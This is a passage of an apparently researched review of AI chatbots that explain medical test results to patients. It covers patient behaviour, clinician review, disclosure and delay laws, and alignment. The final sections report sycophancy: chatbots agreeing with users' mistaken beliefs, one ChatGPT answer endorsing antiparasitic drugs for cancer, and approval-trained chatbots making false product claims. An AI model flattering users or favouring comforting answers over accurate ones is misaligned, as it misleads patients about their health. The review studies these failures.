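All three models are well out of date. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the experiment's main finding is that knowledge wasn't enough. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and human participants. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models in response to the ChatGPT Health triage study described earlier, but it used messages written in the style of patients instead of human participants.

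*Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models vs Peer Patients* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) used 53 questions about blood and urine results from Yahoo! Answers, a website where members of the public answered one another. It compared the top-rated human answers with those of four AI models. GPT-4's answers were rated best for relevance, correctness, helpfulness and safety, but GPT-4 itself rated the full set, and the five medical experts who checked the ranking looked at only seven questions. Some of GPT-4's answers were wrong or ignored the person's circumstances. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and because each model answered each question only once, it couldn't show what happens in a conversation.

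People often ask chatbots about test results. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists interpreting laboratory results among the recurring themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app, but the researchers used those themes to generate artificial questions. There seems to be no published study that follows people through chats about their own laboratory or imaging results and then checks what they concluded.

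### What people leave out

The best evidence on missing information in real chats covers health questions of all kinds. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first without and then with a profile of the user compiled from that person's earlier chats.

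Gemini rated between 20.6% (Nigeria) and 26.3% (Pakistan) of the conversations as high-risk without the profile, and the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the profile was included. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were unsafe for the person asking. For instance, advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but harmful for someone with an ulcer. People had often already told ChatGPT the crucial fact in a different conversation.

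These are ratings of risk, and the study didn't measure whether anyone came to harm. No doctor checked the ratings, and an AI judge may rate any answer as riskier after reading a list of someone's illnesses. The participants were paid online workers, so they may not represent other users in those countries.

The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have started asking newer models harder questions, so the rise doesn't show that the models became less safe.

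People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms. When people thought a chatbot would read their reports instead of a doctor, the reports were about a tenth shorter (229 characters versus 256) and less useful for judging urgency. This was true even of people who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect people doubt that a machine can understand what is particular about their case.

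A doctor can make up for a patient's short message by asking questions. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that doctors' first replies to patients were often a series of questions, while chatbots tended to list possible explanations and occasionally ask a question.

Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a chatbot behave more like a doctor by training it to seek missing details. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and with this modified version. The ordinary version asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the modified one nearly always asked something specific. When one person wanted to understand a recent test result, for example, it asked about recent infections, surgery and injuries. People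 found the modified version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The researchers measured only people's opinions, not whether the answers were more accurate.

A chatbot's questions aren't enough if people don't answer them. In an earlier round of the same research, only one of ten people directly answered the chatbot's questions. Some hadn't noticed the questions in the chatbot's long replies, and others had taken them as things to think about rather than answer.

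Linking a chatbot to the patient's medical record may not make its answers specific to that patient. Danielle Bitterman, a Harvard doctor quoted in The New York Times' *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025), warned that chatbots can drift toward general answers even when they have details about the patient. When *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models the same incomplete medical cases, two models disagreed 34% to 62% of the time, depending on the pair, about whether to answer, ask for more information or leave the decision to someone else.

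The same researchers gave Qwen, one of the models, either information chosen to help with the case or random information about it. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often with the chosen information (68% of cases against 57%). Correct diagnoses rose by less, from 38% to 44%, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that has more of a patient's history may therefore offer a diagnosis more often without an equal gain in accuracy.

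### Leading questions

The way a person asks a question can also affect the answer. The woman from the first example, whose ALT was 41, could ask, "What can make ALT slightly high?" or "It's just the wine I had at the weekend, isn't it?" Alcohol can raise ALT, so a chatbot could accurately reply to the second question that the wine may be the cause. She might stop there and never learn that her medicines or a fatty liver could also explain the result.

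In that example, a true answer misleads her because her question is too narrow. Bean and colleagues saw people ask similarly narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

Chatbots can also be sycophantic, meaning they agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. One probable reason is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like agreement. A leading question reveals which answer the person hopes for.

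*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) measured how common leading questions are in about 11,000 real English-language health conversations. Around 23% of messages that asked about treatment were leading, for example by asking whether a particular drug would work. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these and agreed that 18 (24%) concerned an inappropriate treatment. If that sample is typical, users invite the chatbot to endorse an inappropriate treatment in about 6% of messages about treatment. The clinicians often disagreed, though. Each flagged more than 25 of the 75 messages, but only those 18 were flagged by both.

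Paruchuri and colleagues studied what people asked, so their figures don't show how often chatbots gave in. There are examples of chatbots giving in and of chatbots refusing. For *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Fowler had Robert Wachter, head of medicine at UCSF, grade 12 real ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025. In one, a user asked ChatGPT to tell a man with a testicular tumour why two antiparasitic drugs might help. ChatGPT did so with a string of jokes and didn't mention that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers. Wachter gave the response 1 out of 10. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to agree with a user's theory about the coronavirus vaccine.

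The way someone words a question about a test result may lead the chatbot toward reassurance or alarm. Asking "This is nothing, right?" could leave a person with a different impression of a 4 mm nodule than asking "Is this cancer?", even if both replies are accurate.

### What people gain by asking

A conversation can still help in ways that a summary can't. Mary Beth Schoening, who works in patient advocacy and AI, describes her husband's case in *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (Schoening and Cotliar, 2026). Within a few weeks, he went from playing in a three-day golf tournament to crawling up the stairs because of back pain. His MRI report arrived in the portal before they had seen a specialist. She removed his name, pasted the report into ChatGPT and asked for a plain translation, the possible diagnoses and treatments, and the kind of specialist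 who would handle them.

The answers indicated that he would probably need spinal surgery, and she cried on and off for two days. She still thought it was better to find out at home, because they would have been too shocked to take in much else at the appointment. Over the following days, she asked about two possible operations, their risks and the recovery time. ChatGPT also helped her write a one-page history for his doctors and prepare questions for the surgeon, and she added her own about travel and golf. She checked its account of the MRI by asking a second chatbot, Claude, the same question.

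Schoening believes this got her husband treated sooner, partly because she knew to look for a neurosurgeon. There is some evidence that an explanation can prompt people to act. Research cited by He and colleagues examined an older kind of software that automatically interpreted laboratory results. Among patients with abnormal results, 71% of those who received an interpretation followed up, compared with 49% of those who received only the results.

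Other patients describe similar benefits. Judith Miller, a 77-year-old from Wisconsin, told Scientific American that Claude's explanation of an imaging result helped her participate more in decisions about her care. Stephanie Landa, who has advanced appendix cancer, told The New York Times that absorbing bad news before an appointment lets her make better use of the doctor's time.

The same article shows how differently things can turn out when people ask for a diagnosis. ChatGPT told Mollie Kerr, 26, that her hormone results "most likely" pointed to a pituitary tumour or a related rare condition. Her doctor ordered an MRI, which found no tumour. Elliot Royce, 63, had a partly blocked artery that his doctor wanted to monitor. On ChatGPT's advice, he pressed for a more invasive test, which found an 85% blockage that needed a stent. Such stories can't show which outcome is more common, because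 newspapers rarely report uneventful chats.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot to use before seeing their doctor. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits, though it didn't focus on test results. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 17% used it.

Doctors reported that patients with access to a chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, understood their condition better and were easier to talk to. But these patients were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. These findings come from surveys of only some of the participants, so they are less certain than the results from hospital records.

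The records show that access to the chatbot also changed patients' care. The chatbot nearly always added warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Chen and colleagues found no sign that patients' health worsened in the short term, but they couldn't tell whether patients had avoided unnecessary medicines or missed useful ones. The extra testing is just as hard to judge, for reasons illustrated by Kerr's MRI and Royce's artery test.

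## Which safeguards keep readers' conclusions in line with the result?

A safeguard helps readers if they understand their results more accurately or make better decisions about them. Plain wording and the concern thresholds on graphics described earlier had this effect in experiments with volunteers. The evidence for most other safeguards, including clinician review, is mainly that clinicians or patients like them. In a study where people read about credit cards rather than test results, one kind of chat helped them drop conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

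### A clinician who checks the draft

Stanford Health Care in California has one of the better-documented systems for producing reviewed explanations. Armitage (2025), in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*, describes how it works:

1. A result arrives in the patient's record as data, without interpretation, and the patient can see it as soon as it is ready.
2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts a message that explains the result in plain language.
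3. The doctor reads the draft and edits it if necessary.
4. The doctor sends the message to the patient.

Doctors don't have to use the tool, and those who do are solely responsible for the accuracy of what they send, according to CAP Today's *Stanford clinicians use AI to draft lab test result comments* (2025). In an early pilot with about 40 primary care doctors, half consistently used it as intended, and the others wrote their own comments or none. As of June 2025, Stanford had not yet tried the tool in cancer or blood medicine, where pathology reports are more complex.

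Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed clinicians in a larger pilot that ran from January to March 2025. Of the 244 who tried the tool, 93 responded. Of those, 72% said it produced better explanations, 71% said it made them more efficient and 54% thought it was ready for broad use. The 67 clinicians who reported better explanations are only 27% of everyone who tried the tool. Some who didn't respond may have agreed with them, but clinicians who had stopped using the tool had less reason to respond.

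The written comments were less favourable about accuracy. Of 16 comments on that subject, 13 were negative, and one clinician complained that the drafts left out some laboratory results or explained them incorrectly. Another used the tool less because patients replied with more questions. The drafts may have confused patients, or patients may have understood enough to ask useful questions.

Shah and colleagues didn't survey patients, so their study can't show whether patients understood their results better. The most promising finding for patients may be that 42% of the clinicians felt motivated to send comments more often, because a patient who would otherwise have received only the original report might gain a lot from even an imperfect explanation.

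Clinicians estimated that the tool saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, but individual estimates ranged from 5.0 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes added. At the median rate, a doctor with 20 results a day would save about 22 minutes. These are impressions, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* gives a reason to doubt them. It covers 35 studies of AI used for a similar task, drafting replies to patients' messages. In live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

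Review can also make patients wait. Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, report that heavy editing in the Vermont trial contributed to median delays of 2.94 to 4.21 days before patients got their simplified reports. During that time, a patient who can already see the original report could paste it into a chatbot.

Naidu and colleagues also found that up to 80% of AI texts needed professional correction in controlled settings, compared with fewer than 10% in observational studies. A low correction rate could mean that the drafts were good or the reviewers were less strict. Even mandatory review can miss errors, as some of the Munich trial's simplified reports still contained errors after a radiologist had reviewed them.

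### Next steps, limits and length

"Follow up with your doctor" leaves the reader to decide how soon. She would have two dates to put in a calendar if the explanation said "Repeat this blood test by June 10, and phone the clinic if nobody has called you by June 3." The second date matters because some patients never hear from anyone about their results and need to know when to stop waiting.

The evidence for including a time limit is indirect. Volunteers in the lung-screening survey most often asked for clearer guidance on next steps and urgency, but that doesn't show they would act on it. A time limit also adds a risk. Many original reports don't contain one, so the AI model may make one up, and a date that is too late could reassure readers too much, and more convincingly than a vague sentence would. The date should come from the report or from a clinician who knows the patient.

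Readers may also need to know what their test cannot rule out. Suppose a man with a persistent cough has a clear chest X-ray. He might read, accurately, that his lungs look normal and conclude that he doesn't have cancer. A better explanation would add that an X-ray can miss a small tumour, and that he should go back to his doctor if he is still coughing in three weeks. The warning has to be specific to be useful. Because no test rules out everything, a general disclaimer would apply to every result. It would give readers nothing to act on and might encourage anxious readers to keep checking.

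These additions make an explanation longer, which isn't necessarily a problem. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) compared short and full-length AI explanations at the Royal Marsden, a specialist cancer hospital in London. GPT-4 wrote both versions for each of 60 old CT reports, half from people with bowel cancer and half from people with lung cancer. Three radiologists rated the bowel cancer explanations, and three others rated the lung cancer ones.

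The radiologists preferred the full-length versions for bowel cancer and the summaries for lung cancer. When the researchers combined the two groups, the preferences cancelled out. The type of cancer may not be the reason for the disagreement, because different radiologists rated each set. Their written comments show which problems they noticed in each version:

| Problem | Comments on summaries | Comments on full-length versions |
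| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect statements | 13 | 15 |
| Language still too complex | 12 | 6 |
| Missing information | 6 | 3 |

Both the full-length versions and the summaries contained mistakes. One full-length version described bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs as "lung cancer spots", which could make a patient think she had a second cancer. One summary called a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, a "tumour".

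The difference in complex language probably comes from the instructions rather than the length. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write the summaries in "professional language" but told it to avoid jargon in the full-length versions. The experiment therefore compared two writing styles as well as two lengths.

Three patient representatives also rated explanations of 20 of the reports and preferred the full-length versions. All three had experience of imaging research, and they saw only explanations that the radiologists had scored highly for accuracy. One wanted the full report for herself and the summary for her husband, which suggests offering both. But Ribeiro and colleagues collected only ratings, so their study can't show which version patients would misunderstand less. They also argue that radiologists are too busy to check every AI explanation, so the models will have to become safe enough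 to need much less checking.

### Questions to ask and questions to answer

As the example of the pregnant woman's creatinine showed, a patient may not know which facts matter. A list of questions to ask the doctor can help bring up some of them. If the list includes "Could any of my medicines have raised this?", the patient doesn't need to know already that some medicines can.

*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could use laboratory results, diagnoses and medicines to write lists of questions for patients to ask their doctors. Two models generated 486 questions for nine real, anonymous patients, and the researchers revised the models' instructions using family doctors' ratings. Then 134 adults rated 30 of GPT-4o's questions, presented with three hypothetical patients. Twenty-five questions had an average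 score of at least 3.5 out of 5 for being understandable, but only 19 did for being useful, so at least six were understandable but fell below that score for usefulness.

He and colleagues cite earlier research in which question lists, usually generic and on paper, improved patients' recall and their conversations with doctors. That makes AI-written lists promising, but the 134 adults rated questions about someone else's results, and their ratings don't show whether patients would ask the questions or understand their own results better afterwards. The researchers conclude that clinicians still need to check the lists.

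An AI could also ask the reader to explain the result in her own words. Clinicians call this teach-back and use it to check what a patient has understood before she leaves. The woman with the 4 mm lung nodule might write, "It's harmless, so I don't need another scan."

The Colorado study showed that written answers can reveal mistakes like this one, but the researchers didn't try to correct them. A chatbot would also have to recognise the mistake. If it tends to agree with people, it might praise the woman's summary instead. She would also have to reply, and people often don't answer a chatbot's questions.

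### Correcting a conclusion the text doesn't support

Once a chatbot has found a reader's mistake, more information may not be enough to correct it. The evidence comes from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a study of credit decisions published in September. Participants read explanations of why an AI model had given someone a low score on an application for a higher credit card limit. These explanations described the model's own decision, whereas AI explanations of test results describe a finding by a laboratory or doctor.

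The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each person saw three explanations, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. No single explanation contained the answers to all four. When an answer was missing, people rarely noticed and inferred a plausible one instead. One participant saw that three factors had lowered the applicant's score and concluded that the applicant should increase all three. The explanation didn't support this, because a factor can lower a score by being too high.

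People then saw all three explanations together, which between them contained every answer. Many kept their original conclusions, and some thought a second explanation confirmed their mistaken ones. An ordinary chatbot that gave the right explanation often failed to change their minds too, because it didn't tell them why their earlier reasoning was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a chatbot that takes three steps:

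1. It checks whether the explanation the person is reading can answer the question.
2. If it can't, the chatbot tells the person why.
3. The chatbot then provides an explanation that does answer the question.

In an online study of 316 people, this approach significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that the explanations didn't support. The result fits earlier research on learning that Xuan and colleagues cite. In that research, people corrected a false belief more readily when a text named it and explained why it was wrong than when the text gave only the correct information.

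A chatbot of this kind would point out to the woman with the nodule that the sentence about low-risk patients doesn't show whether she is one, then ask whether she has ever smoked. An ordinary chatbot might instead add accurate facts about nodules without correcting her mistake.

The method might work less well in medicine. In the credit study, a computer could calculate the missing answer from the AI model, but a medical answer may depend on something only the patient knows or on a test nobody has done yet. A frightened patient may also be less willing to give up a reassuring conclusion than a volunteer reading about a stranger's credit card.

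### Telling patients that an AI wrote the message

California requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when a message about their health was written by AI. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces the enacted text, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the requirement as existing law in May 2026. A letter or email must begin with a prominent notice, and a chat must display one throughout. The message must also tell the patient how to reach a human.

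Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic that used a tool like Stanford's could therefore send its reviewed explanations without a label. The law also doesn't cover a patient who pastes her result into a general chatbot.

The label itself may do little to help a reader judge the text, as Shekar and colleagues' experiment suggested. The instructions for reaching a human are probably more useful, because they give a worried or confused reader something to do. The law's exemption for reviewed messages removes these instructions along with the label, which is a weakness.

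### Holding back cancer results

Some US states delay the electronic release of results that may reveal cancer. They can do this because the federal ban on information blocking doesn't apply to delays that a law requires.

The Kentucky General Assembly (2022) set a 72-hour delay for pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer and for tests that could reveal genetic markers, though a provider can release a result sooner. Texas law covers the same kinds of results but prohibits electronic release before the third day after the result is final. It took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Texas Medical Association's *TMA’s First 2025 Legislative Victory Protects Sensitive Test Results* (2025). The law protects people who fail to comply from legal liability and professional discipline, so there is little means of enforcing it.

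In 2022, California revised its law to limit immediate electronic access to certain sensitive results, including new or recurrent cancers and positive HIV tests, according to AHRQ, a US government healthcare research agency. The version in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, last updated in January 2026, covers both scans and laboratory tests and counts posting to a patient portal as internet posting.

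Supporters of a delay want to give doctors time to break bad news in person. Under the Texas law, according to HIPAA Journal, a doctor can still phone the patient at any time. But three days may not be long enough. If a biopsy result becomes final on a Friday, the portal can release it on Monday, so the doctor may have only the weekend to call.

The best evidence on what patients want comes from a Texas hospital, before the state's law took effect. For *Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* (2026), Sheena Bhalla and colleagues surveyed people diagnosed with cancer at UT Southwestern in Dallas between 2019 and 2023, and received 2,412 responses. Most people had heard the news from their clinical team, but 170 (7%) had learned it from the portal. That share may be higher now, because some of these patients were diagnosed before the federal rules took effect in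 2021.

Of the people who learned of their cancer diagnosis from the portal, 59% were alone at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access*. About half searched the internet for more information. Mirza (2026) reports in *The Third Reader* that more than a third of those who searched did so for at least five hours before contacting their care team. Patients have also used AI to interpret screenshots of their reports while waiting to hear from a clinician, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a study based on patients' own accounts.

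In Dallas, 75% of respondents preferred to hear any future cancer diagnosis from a clinician, and 23% preferred the portal. AMA's *States move to give patients more control over test results* describes an earlier survey of 1,000 patients, in which 65% wanted to talk to a doctor before seeing life-changing results. These preferences can be consistent with the finding by Steitz and colleagues that almost all portal users wanted immediate release, because that survey covered test results in general. A person can reasonably want her cholesterol result immediately but prefer to hear a cancer diagnosis from her doctor.

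Delaying everyone's results would go against the wishes of many of the people the delay is meant to protect. In Bhalla's survey, 54% of the people who had learned of their cancer from the portal would choose the portal again, while 42% would prefer a clinician. The experience didn't necessarily win them over, since people who like portals are more likely to check them first.

Patients also have practical reasons to object to delays. In *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, Dutch portal users who shortened their chosen delay valued transparency and time to prepare for appointments. Others had chosen longer delays because they found the results hard to understand, so a clear explanation might reduce demand for delays.

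In *A new cancer diagnosis is never good*, a commentary on Bhalla's survey, Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches (2026) warn that delays can reduce patients' control and make missed follow-up more likely. They would rather let patients decide when and how the portal notifies them. A patient could then turn off alerts while waiting for a biopsy result but still look it up when she felt ready.

The survey suggests that a three-day delay would help only some patients. Of the people who learned their result from the portal, 45% discussed it with their clinical team within three days and 78% within a week. If those conversations had happened on the same dates, a three-day delay would have let that 45% hear from a clinician first. The share could be higher if the delay prompted doctors to call sooner, or lower if they took longer to call because of it.

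Only 17% of invited patients responded, and they were more likely than those who didn't respond to be married or living with a partner. The survey may therefore understate how many people were alone when they read their results. Bhalla and colleagues asked patients about their preferences and experiences, but not about what they understood. A delay changes who explains the result first, but the patient may still misunderstand it when she reads the report.

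### A model explanation, line by line

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how these safeguards might fit together. A man of 62 with no symptoms does a routine home test for blood in his stool. On March 19, his portal shows "Faecal immunochemical test: POSITIVE, 34 µg/g (cutoff 20). Colonoscopy within 8 weeks." In the table, "untested" means none of the studies described so far tested that kind of line on people reading about a medical result.

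| Line in the explanation | What supports it | How well tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "An AI program drafted this message, and Dr Osei has checked it." | Staff in Vermont removed unsupported suggestions from most of the AI summaries they reviewed. | Review corrects some texts; its effect on readers is untested |
| "Your test found blood in your stool. You need a colonoscopy to find out why." | Far more volunteers recognised prostate cancer in a plain report than in standard ones. | Tested on volunteers, with text written by people |
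| "Of every 100 people with this result, about 4 have bowel cancer and 96 do not." | Nearly everyone who saw only a relative risk guessed the absolute risks wrongly. | Tested for what people believe, not what they do |
| "Piles can also cause bleeding, but having them does not rule out cancer. Neither does feeling well." | Xuan and colleagues' chatbot helped people recognise unsupported conclusions. | Tested only in chats about credit; untested here |
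| "Have the colonoscopy by May 14. If we have not called you by March 26, phone 555-0142." | Volunteers who read lung-screening summaries wanted clearer next steps and urgency. | Untested |
| "If you pass a lot of blood or feel faint, go to the emergency department now." | Waiting for the appointment would be dangerous in these cases. | Untested |
| "You could ask us: Should I stop any of my medicines before the colonoscopy?" | Adults rated most AI-written questions understandable and useful. | Ratings only |
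| "A line-by-line explanation of the full report is below." | Three patient representatives at the Royal Marsden preferred full-length versions. | Ratings only |
| "In your own words, what does this result mean, and what will you do next?" | Written answers in Colorado revealed mistakes that confidence ratings had missed. | Tested as a way to find mistakes, not to correct them |

Suppose the man answers the last question by writing that the blood is probably from his piles, so he will repeat the test next year. The AI could truthfully reply that piles are a common cause of bleeding, but he might then cancel the colonoscopy. A better reply would tell him that the stool test can't show where the blood came from, so repeating it wouldn't settle the question, and that he still needs the colonoscopy by May 14.

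## Is a misread explanation a failure of AI alignment?

The man with the positive stool test could cancel his colonoscopy after reading an explanation in which every sentence was true. Calling that an alignment failure is reasonable if the explanation, or the training of the model that wrote it, made his mistake more likely. Researchers have shown how training could make such mistakes more likely, but nobody appears to have shown this happening with medical results.

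### What alignment means here

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to do what serves the people it is meant to serve. The hard part is deciding what "serves" means. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and lists six goals that researchers often confuse with one another. Four of these goals would each lead to a different reply if the man asked a chatbot, "It's just my piles, isn't it?"

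| Goal | The AI does what... | A reply that fits the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | he tells it to do | "Piles can cause bleeding, yes." |
| Preferences | his behaviour shows he prefers | "Very likely. Try not to worry." |
| Informed desires | he would want if he were rational and informed | "This test can't show where the blood came from." |
| Interests | is best for him | "It can't show that, so please keep your colonoscopy appointment." |

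The other two goals are intentions and values, and Shen and colleagues choose values.

A human-side alignment failure occurs when experts would accept the AI's output, but what the person believes or does as a result doesn't serve their interests. Serving someone's interests doesn't always mean following medical advice. An 88-year-old woman who understands her result and decides against a colonoscopy may be choosing well. The same decision would be a failure if she made it because of a false belief.

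This has no standard name, but several researchers use similar ideas. Shen and colleagues use "bidirectional" alignment to mean both fitting AI to people and helping people to understand, criticise and adapt to AI. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025) continued that work in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, with a workshop on how people and AI adapt to each other. This broad research programme doesn't imply that every misreading is an alignment failure.

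Reani and Tian (2026) come closer in *LCAM*. They argue that a factually adequate answer can still do harm if users can't recognise its limits or judge whether it applies to them. They say an answer can "underfit" by giving too little support, or "overreach" by claiming too much authority or intimacy. An explanation that never mentioned piles to the man would underfit, while one written to soothe him in the voice of an old family doctor would overreach. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't claim to have validated it.

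*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also defines harm by what happens to the person. In its study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, an exchange is disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or moves their judgements or actions away from their own values. This definition is wider than human-side failure because it also covers answers no expert would accept, such as confirming a delusion.

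### Five steps from result to action

For an explanation to lead to a good decision, five things normally have to go right:

| Step | Success | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation is accurate | It states that the test found blood | It states that the test was negative |
| It covers what matters to this person | It mentions that piles don't rule out cancer | It leaves piles out |
| He understands it | He knows the source of the blood is still unknown | He thinks the test detected his piles |
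| He gives it the right weight | He sees a 4% chance of cancer as a good reason for a colonoscopy | He treats 4% as zero |
| He acts on it | He has the colonoscopy | He means to go but never does |

The chance that all five succeed is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(all five) = P(accurate) × P(covers what matters | accurate) × P(understands | first two) × P(weighs correctly | first three) × P(acts | first four)

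Suppose each probability is 90%. Of 1,000 readers, 900 would get an accurate explanation, 810 one that also covered what mattered to them, 729 would understand it, 656 would give it the right weight and 590 would act on it:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

About four readers in ten fail at some step, even though each step looks reliable. Making every explanation accurate would raise the share who succeed at every step to only 66%, while raising each of the last three steps from 90% to 95% would bring it to 69%. These numbers are invented, but Bean and colleagues found a large gap between models working alone and people using them, which suggests that the later steps deserve at least as much attention as accuracy.

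A human-side failure happens when the first two steps succeed and a later one fails. The second step is hard to judge because the result depends on what the expert knows. An expert who sees only the stool test might approve an explanation that doesn't mention piles, while one who knows the man has piles might reject it. The same text could then count as a fault in the AI's output or as a human-side failure. The fairest standard is to give the expert everything the AI had, plus anything a sensible follow-up question would have revealed.

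The product also leaves out people who do the right thing despite a failed step. The man might misunderstand the explanation completely and still have his colonoscopy because the clinic phones him. If r is the share of such people among those who fail at some step, then:

P(right action) = P(all five) + (1 − P(all five)) × r

If r is 50%, the total rises from 59% to about 80%. A clinic could therefore do more good by phoning everyone who tests positive than by improving the explanation.

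People can also take the wrong action and still have a good health outcome. In the invented example, 96 of every 100 people with this result don't have bowel cancer, so most of those who cancelled would not be harmed. Cancelling would still be a bad decision, but a researcher who counted only missed cancers would need a very large study to see that.

A developer can't always improve one step without affecting the others. A two-sentence explanation might be easier to understand but leave out the part about piles. A gentler tone might help a frightened reader take in the facts but also lead her to give them too little weight.

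### How training on approval could favour comfort

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices.
3. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

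People choose between explanations straight after reading them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that training on these choices therefore favours whatever wins immediate approval. Someone comparing two explanations of a stool test can tell which is clearer and more comforting, but not which would lead more people to have a colonoscopy.

Suppose the choice is between these two explanations:

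- A: "Try not to worry. Most people with this result do not have cancer."
- B: "Most people with this result do not have cancer, but about 4 in 100 do, so you need a colonoscopy."

Both are true. Suppose 70% of people prefer A. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

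Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training then does with such a gap. In the idealised case:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot was equally likely to write A or B before training, it will write A 70% of the time when β is 1 and about 93% of the time when β is 3. At the higher setting, the chatbot favors A much more strongly than the raters did, since their preference was only moderate.

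Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user on those prompts but reduced it on the others, where corrections scored higher. Stronger training on such scores therefore doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic.

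The clearest evidence that approval can come apart from benefit is about shopping. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a chatbot. One learned from ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. Another AI model stood in for the human raters during training. The researchers then had 200 online participants use one version or the other to shop for a product with a required feature:

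| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after the chat, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions at first, so a company that collected only those early ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second. But the approval-trained chatbot misled people partly by making false claims, such as saying a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. An expert would have rejected those answers, so this wasn't a human-side failure as defined here.

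The same limit applies to research on warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell most when users expressed vulnerability, as people reading a worrying test result may well do. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the instructions for the warmer style, which were to reassure and comfort the user while keeping every fact the same. The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than for approval, but their result matters here because a company that trained on approval might get warmth as a side effect, if people prefer it.

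Evidence from real users is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 5% of those on healthcare and wellness had at least moderate potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had this potential. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average where they had acted on the AI's advice or accepted its moral judgement in ways that didn't fit their own values. That makes sense, because people won't mark a conversation down for a false belief they haven't noticed, but they may do so if they regret a message they sent.

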